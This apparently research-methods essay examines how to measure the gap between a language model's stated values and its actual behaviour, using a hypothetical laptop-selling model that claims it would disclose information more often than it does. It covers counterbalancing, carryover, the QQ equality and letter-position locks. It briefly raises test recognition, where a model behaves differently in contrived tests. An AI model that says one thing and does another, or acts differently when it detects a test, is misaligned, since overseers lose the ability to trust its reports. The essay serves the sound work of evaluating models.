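| Huang and colleagues | A value questionnaire and choices in scenarios | Fresh contexts for models; questionnaire first for people |
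| Blandfort and Pawar | Predicted and measured rates of behavior | Apparently fresh contexts, since predictions and tests use separate calls; some prompts include earlier results on purpose |
| Xu and colleagues | Stated views and actions in matching situations | Fresh contexts implied, since the score treats each question as its own prompt |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Ratings of statements and advice in matching scenarios | Not stated; tests described as single-turn |
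| Mahajan and colleagues | Choices between abstract values and choices in dilemmas | Not stated in the main text; separate procedures |
| Han and colleagues | Personality questionnaires and behavioral tasks | Not stated in the main text |
| Kang and colleagues | An opening statement and choices in workplace scenarios | Same context, without an unasked group |

Most of these studies used fresh contexts, or probably did, so the gaps they found between words and actions mostly concern how well a model's answers predict its behavior in a separate context. Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the links between personality scores and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction known from people, about what chance would produce. If the models couldn't see their questionnaire answers during the tasks, these results don't show whether they would have acted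 on those answers had they seen them.

Comparing results across the rows can't show the effect of pairing, because the studies also differ in their questions, models and answer options. The options alone can have a large effect. For Llama-3.1-405B, allowing neutral answers in Mahajan and colleagues' questions about abstract values raised the correlation with its choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. An experiment on pairing therefore has to use the same model, questions and answer options in both arrangements.

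## What counterbalancing removes and what it leaves

A researcher who takes both measurements in one conversation can counterbalance their order and average the gaps between the two results. The average is correct if coming second shifts both results by the same amount. It is too small if the question and the sale each move the other's result closer to their own.

### An additive model of the two orders

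Let *S* be the rate at which the model says it would disclose in a fresh context, and *B* the rate at which it discloses in a fresh sale. Three more terms describe what happens to the measurement that comes second:

- *p*, the position effect, which adds the same amount to either measurement when it comes second
- *x*, the carryover from the question to the sale
- *y*, the carryover from the sale to the self-report

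If these effects simply add up, the two orders give the following results.

| | Self-report | Disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | *S* | *B* + *p* + *x* | (*S* − *B*) − *p* − *x* |
| Sale first | *S* + *p* + *y* | *B* | (*S* − *B*) + *p* + *y* |

The position effect shrinks one gap and widens the other, so it disappears from the average:

average gap = (*S* − *B*) + (*y* − *x*) / 2

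The carryover terms cancel only if *x* and *y* are equal. Koner (2024) derives the same result in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* for medical studies in which every patient receives two treatments, with half the patients receiving them in each order. In both cases, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers.

For the laptop seller, *S* is 90% and *B* is 60%, so the true gap is 30 points. The table shows what a researcher would find under different patterns of influence.

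| What happens in second position | Gap, question first | Gap, sale first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 − 60 = 30 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 30 |
| Coming second adds 5 points | 90 − 65 = 25 | 95 − 60 = 35 | 30 |
| Each result moves 15 points toward the other | 90 − 75 = 15 | 75 − 60 = 15 | 15 |
| Both of these at once | 90 − 80 = 10 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 15 |
| The question raises disclosure by 15 points, but the sale has no effect | 90 − 75 = 15 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 22.5 |
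| Each result moves 5 points away from the other | 90 − 55 = 35 | 95 − 60 = 35 | 35 |

Counterbalancing works in the second row but fails in the third, where it hides half of the gap. Because the self-report starts above the disclosure rate, assimilation lowers the self-report and raises the disclosure rate, which gives *x* and *y* opposite signs. Contrast also gives them opposite signs, so averaging can't cancel either effect.

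Counterbalancing cancels carryover that raises or lowers both results by the same amount. Test recognition might work this way. If asking the question first makes the model disclose more often, and running a contrived sale first makes it promise to disclose more often, both rates could rise by 5 points and the average gap would still be 30 points. Whether counterbalancing gives the right gap therefore depends partly on which account of carryover is correct, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

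Comparing the gaps in the two orders can miss an order effect. In the third row, the gap is 15 points in both orders, but disclosure is 60% when the sale comes first and 75% when it comes second. Comparing each measurement across the two orders would reveal this difference.

Adding the same position effect to both results is also only an approximation, since percentages can't exceed 100. An effect of 15 points could raise disclosure from 60% to 75%, but it couldn't raise the self-report from 90% to 105%. If coming second instead changes the log-odds of both results equally, an effect that raises disclosure from 60% to 65% would raise the self-report only from 90% to about 92%. The gap would then be 25 points when the self-report comes first and about 32 when disclosure comes first. These average a little over 28 points, compared with 30 without a position effect, so even a pure position effect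 would not cancel completely.

### Using only the first result

The simplest remedy is to calculate the gap using only the first measurement in each conversation. This gives 90% for the self-reports, from the question-first conversations, and 60% for the sales, from the others, with no carryover or position effect in either figure.

Patients differ greatly from one another, so the main attraction of a crossover trial in medicine is that it compares each patient with themselves. Koner notes the common criticism that analyzing only the first period, which discards that comparison, removes the reason for running a crossover trial at all.

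The objection has much less force for a language model. Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, compare a crossover trial with a study that takes the same number of measurements but only one from each patient. If there is no carryover and the groups are equal in size, the variances of the two estimates have this ratio:

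crossover variance / single-measurement variance = 1 / (1 + *v*)

Here *v* is the variance between patients divided by the variance of repeated measurements on the same patient. If *v* is 4, the crossover trial has a fifth of the variance. But repeated runs of one model from one prompt start identical, so *v* is zero, the ratio is 1, and the crossover design does not reduce the variance.

When a researcher uses many different scenarios, *v* is no longer zero, because the model may disclose readily in some and rarely in others. But the researcher can run the question and the sale in separate fresh contexts for each scenario, then compare the two results without any carryover. Drug trials can't do this with a single patient, because researchers can't return the patient to the state they were in before the first drug.

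Doctors try to approximate this with a washout period, a break that gives the first drug time to leave the body. Koner points out that a break can't undo a change in behavior, such as a patient becoming more careful about taking their pills. For a model, an unrelated task between the question and the sale is an even weaker washout, because the question usually stays in the context word for word.

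Counterbalancing is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's fresh gap. It is mainly useful for measuring how much each result changes when its test comes second, which requires running the tests in both orders.

### Adding groups that get only one measurement

The two orders supply only four percentages, and the model above has five unknown quantities, so even accurate percentages don't show why a result changed. For example, if disclosure rises from 60% to 75% after the question, all 15 points could come from carryover, or 5 could come from a position effect and 10 from carryover.

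The position effect may also differ between the two measurements. A long conversation, whatever its topic, could make the model more forthcoming in sales and more modest about itself. That would produce the same four figures as assimilation. Koner describes the equivalent problem in trials, where a carryover effect can't be distinguished from a treatment that works differently in each period. According to *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, trials with two treatments and two periods can't identify carryover without further assumptions.

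Two extra groups solve this problem. Both start with the same unrelated conversation of similar length, then one runs the sale and the other asks the value question. Suppose disclosure is 65% and the self-report is 95% in these groups, while both are 75% in the main experiment. The position effect is then 5 points for each measurement. Carryover has raised disclosure by another 10 points and lowered the self-report by 20.

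Psychologists have long added groups to separate the effect of a measurement from the effect they want to study. In 1949, Richard Solomon proposed a design for experiments that test people, give some of them a treatment, such as a training course, and test them again. The first test might change how people respond to the course. Solomon therefore used four groups:

| | First test | No first test |
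|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Test, treatment, test | Treatment, test |
| No treatment | Test, test | Test |

If the treatment has a larger or smaller effect among people who took the first test, the test has changed what the experiment was supposed to measure. An ordinary control group can't reveal this, because both groups take the first test.

*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies of this kind outside the laboratory. In one, Norwegian students trained to teach sex education to their peers, some after answering an 80-item questionnaire. The table covers students who were sexually active before the study and gives the share who had used a condom the last time they had sex.

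| | Answered the questionnaire first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 70% | 43% |
| Not trained | 51% | 52% |
| Difference | +19 points | −9 points |

The training seems to have worked only for students who had answered the questionnaire. But the smallest group had 49 students, students dropped out of the groups at different rates, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year.

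A study of health visits to Cherokee women suggested the opposite. The visits raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 percentage points among women who had been interviewed beforehand and by 13 among those who had not, though this difference may well be due to chance. McCambridge and colleagues found too few good studies to conclude whether questionnaires bias such trials.

Solomon's design is useful for testing interventions on models. Suppose a new system prompt that stresses honesty raises disclosure from 60% to 85% in sales without the value question, and from 75% to 90% in sales that follow it. A researcher who always asked the question first would report an effect of 15 points for a prompt that adds 25 in ordinary sales, because the question alone had already raised disclosure from 60% to 75%.

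If there is no intervention and the researcher only wants to measure the gap between the model's stated values and its behavior, the two-order design already contains the single-measurement groups. Later text can't affect a result the model has already produced, so a sale that comes first is equivalent to a sale with nothing after it. This holds only if the opening instructions don't mention the second task. An instruction such as "You will answer some questions about your values after this sale" would let the questions influence the sale even though they come later.

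### Why a carryover test is a bad way to choose the analysis

A researcher may hope to use all the data when carryover is absent and only the first results when it is present. In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a way to do this in crossover trials. The researcher first tests for a difference in carryover, usually at a lenient 10% significance level. If the difference is not significant, the researcher analyzes both periods, and otherwise only the first.

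The test compares the totals of the two measurements in each order. For the laptop seller with 15 points of assimilation, they are:

question first: 90 + 75 = 165

sale first: 75 + 60 = 135

The position effect is in both totals and cancels out, so the 30-point difference between them is *x* − *y*. Half of that difference is the 15 points missing from the average gap.

In 1989 Peter Freeman showed that the procedure, which statisticians had recommended for years, produces misleading results, for two main reasons.

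One problem is that the test often misses real carryover. With 25 conversations in each order, it would miss the seller's 30-point difference in more than 40% of experiments. In those experiments, the researcher would find no significant carryover, average the two orders and report a gap of around 15 points. In clinical trials, differences between patients weaken the test further. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 trials and found no evidence that any had controlled for carryover. Four had tested for it and found no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that carryover was absent, because such tests often have low power.

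The procedure also uses the same data twice. Suppose a seller has no gap and no carryover, but by chance it makes unusually many promises in the conversations that start with the question. This makes the totals differ, so the test may signal carryover. The researcher then discards the second measurements and calculates the gap from the first ones, which include the extra promises.

Kabaila and Giri give the correlation between the carryover estimate and the first-period estimate. It is about 0.71 when subjects don't differ from one another, as in repeated runs from one prompt, and approaches 1 when they differ greatly. From this, the rate of false findings can be calculated for a 10% carryover test followed by a 5% test of the gap:

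- In 90% of experiments, the carryover test correctly finds nothing. The analysis of both periods then reports a false gap 5% of the time, which adds 4.5 percentage points.
- In the other 10%, the carryover test gives a false alarm. The first-period analysis then reports a false gap about 25% of the time with a correlation of 0.71, and up to 50% as the correlation approaches 1. This adds 2.5 to 5 points.

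The total rate is 7% to 9.5% instead of the intended 5%, even though there is no carryover. Using the first results every time would have kept it at 5%.

Researchers can correct the procedure by making the first-period test much stricter. According to Koner, Stephen Senn proposed in 1996 multiplying the two significance levels, which gives 0.5% in this example. But such a strict test will miss many real differences in the cases where the researcher suspects carryover.

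Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper criticized it. The procedure can lead to different analyses within one study. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* used only the first period for a calculation test, where it had found significant carryover, but both periods for number location and letter cancellation tests, where it had found none. Donepezil had no significant effect on any of the three tests.

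For the laptop seller, the researcher should decide before the experiment to calculate the gap from only the measurements taken first. The measurements taken second can then be used to estimate how much each measurement shifts when it follows the other. Confidence intervals around those estimates show how much carryover the experiment could have missed.

### What the QQ equality can show

Human survey answers follow a surprising rule about order, which Kang proposes as a check on language models. The QQ (quantum question) equality concerns two yes/no questions asked one after the other. It states that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders:

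*q* = (share who answer differently, A first) − (share who answer differently, B first) = 0

In the 1997 Gallup poll on Bill Clinton and Al Gore, 22.1% of people gave the two men different honesty ratings when Clinton came first, and 22.5% did when Gore came first. But both men were rated more honest when Gore came first, Clinton by 7 points and Gore by 8. Since the share of people who rated them differently hardly changed, the share who called both honest must have been about 7 points higher in that version, and the share who called neither honest about 7 points lower.

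The rule comes from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In this model, answering one question changes the state that the next question measures. The model predicts the equality without adjustable parameters, and earlier researchers found that the equality held closely in 72 sets of human data.

It would be useful if the equality could identify the cause of an order effect, but Kang proves that simple repetition satisfies it too. Suppose that in second position the laptop seller repeats its first answer half the time, and otherwise behaves as it would in a fresh context. Counting a disclosure as a "yes", its results are:

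disclosure after the question = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

self-report after the sale = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%

In the example where counterbalancing hides half the gap, the model's words and actions can differ only in the half of conversations where it doesn't repeat itself. Two independent results differ in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, of cases, so words and actions differ in 21% of conversations in both orders. The QQ equality therefore holds exactly, even though the average gap is wrong by 15 points.

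A violation of the equality is somewhat more informative. If the seller repeats its promise in half the sales, but a sale never affects its self-report, words and actions differ in 21% of conversations when the question comes first and 42% when the sale comes first. In this example, the violation reflects carryover that is stronger in one direction. But other patterns can also violate the equality, such as when a model repeats "yes" more often than "no". Kang concludes that neither passing nor failing the check identifies what caused the answers.

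### Answers that are nearly certain

The check also works only if the model's answers vary. Kang calls a pair of questions saturated if the model gives one option a probability above 99% in more than half of the positions where he measured its answer. Of the 18 pairs he tested on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 17 were saturated, and with a threshold of 95%, all 18 were. Asking the model to play a survey respondent hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs he tested that way were still saturated.

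Saturation can hide an order effect. Suppose an earlier answer lowers the log-odds of disclosure by 2. If the model discloses in 60% of fresh sales, the rate falls to 17%, which even a small experiment would detect. If it discloses in 99.9%, the rate falls only to 99.3%. The shift in log-odds is the same, but a researcher who runs 100 sales in each condition will probably see no difference.

An order effect can look total when a model is nearly certain of its answer in either order, because a change of order that changes the answer then switches it completely. In one of Kang's question pairs, the probability of a "yes" to one question differed by 0.99 between the two orders. This shows that order matters for that pair, but not that the first question would have much influence on an answer the model was less certain of.

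The QQ equality can hold trivially when a model always gives the same answer to both questions. For one pair, Qwen always answered no to both questions in one order. In the other order, it had a 39% probability of answering yes to both and a 61% probability of answering no to both. Each question's rate of "yes" therefore changed by 39 percentage points, but *q* was zero because the two answers matched every time in both orders.

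An average over many scenarios can hide saturation. If a model always discloses in 60 laptop scenarios and never discloses in 40 others, its overall rate is 60%. The value question can change that rate only by reversing an almost certain choice in some scenarios, even though 60% appears to leave plenty of room to move in both directions.

A researcher should therefore look at the fresh results for each scenario before testing any carryover, and keep the scenarios in which the model discloses only some of the time. The baseline then has to come from new runs, because a scenario picked for its middling disclosure rate may have reached that rate by chance. Kang's evidence comes from one small model forced to choose between two labels, so larger models and open-ended sales conversations may vary more.

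### Option order is a separate problem

Researchers also counterbalance the options within a single question, because models often favor an option for its letter or its place in the list. To cancel this bias, a researcher labels honesty "A" and profit "B" in half of the runs and swaps the letters in the other half. This option order is separate from the measurement order, which is whether the question or the sale comes first, so balancing one does not balance the other.

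Balancing the options can also hide a bias toward one letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and asked them to answer with a single letter. They collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model, 20 with each arrangement of the letters. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because B stood for opposite choices in the two arrangements, the average showed Opus choosing each side half the time, as an undecided model would.

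Won and colleagues call this a position lock. They measured how decisive each model seemed with an index based on *P*, the share of answers that favored a given side of a dilemma:

index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |*P* − 0.5|

The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly. A dilemma with a complete lock also contributes 0. The three models with the lowest scores were also the most often locked, and across all nine models the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. The researchers caution that this correlation largely follows from the definitions, because every locked dilemma lowers the index.

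Testing the same three models through different software gave better evidence. Below, a dilemma counts as locked if the model chooses the same letter most often in both arrangements.

| | Original software: index / locked | Direct API: index / locked | Reasoning enabled: index / locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 / 61% | 0.66 / 39% | 0.64 / 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 / 50% | 0.79 / 28% | 0.67 / 17% |
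| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 / 100% | No usable answers | 0.63 / 22% |

An undecided model would give the same majority letter in both arrangements about 34% of the time by chance. Opus and DeepSeek were clearly above this rate in the original software, but Sonnet's 50% was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Both Claude models became much more decisive when the researchers switched to the direct API. Reasoning was off before and after the switch, so it can't explain the increase. Even in the last column, Opus wrote out reasoning for only about 18% of the prompts. Won and colleagues don't treat any column as a model's true values. They claim that a score near zero can't be interpreted until a researcher has ruled out a lock.

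If the sale is a written choice between two lettered options, a lock on one letter can look like evidence for weak transfer. A seller that always answers B will disclose in 50% of sales after counterbalancing, whether or not a value question came first. The researcher will find no carryover, because the model isn't responding to what the options say. If the value question has the same format and the model always answers B there too, the self-report will be 50% and the gap between self-report and behavior will be zero, as if the model had described its behavior perfectly.

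To detect this, a researcher can report the results for each arrangement of the letters alongside the average, which can hide large differences between them. In Kang's results, for example, the average *q* for one pair of questions was +0.18, but *q* was −0.56 with one arrangement and +0.92 with the other.

A model can also repeat in the sale the letter it gave in answer to the question. If B means "disclose" in both, a model that does this after answering B will appear to keep its promise. The researcher should assign the letters separately for each measurement, so that "disclose" has the same letter in both for only half of the conversations. If promises predict disclosure when the letters match but silence when they don't, the model is repeating a letter. If they predict disclosure equally well in both cases, the model is following what its answer meant.
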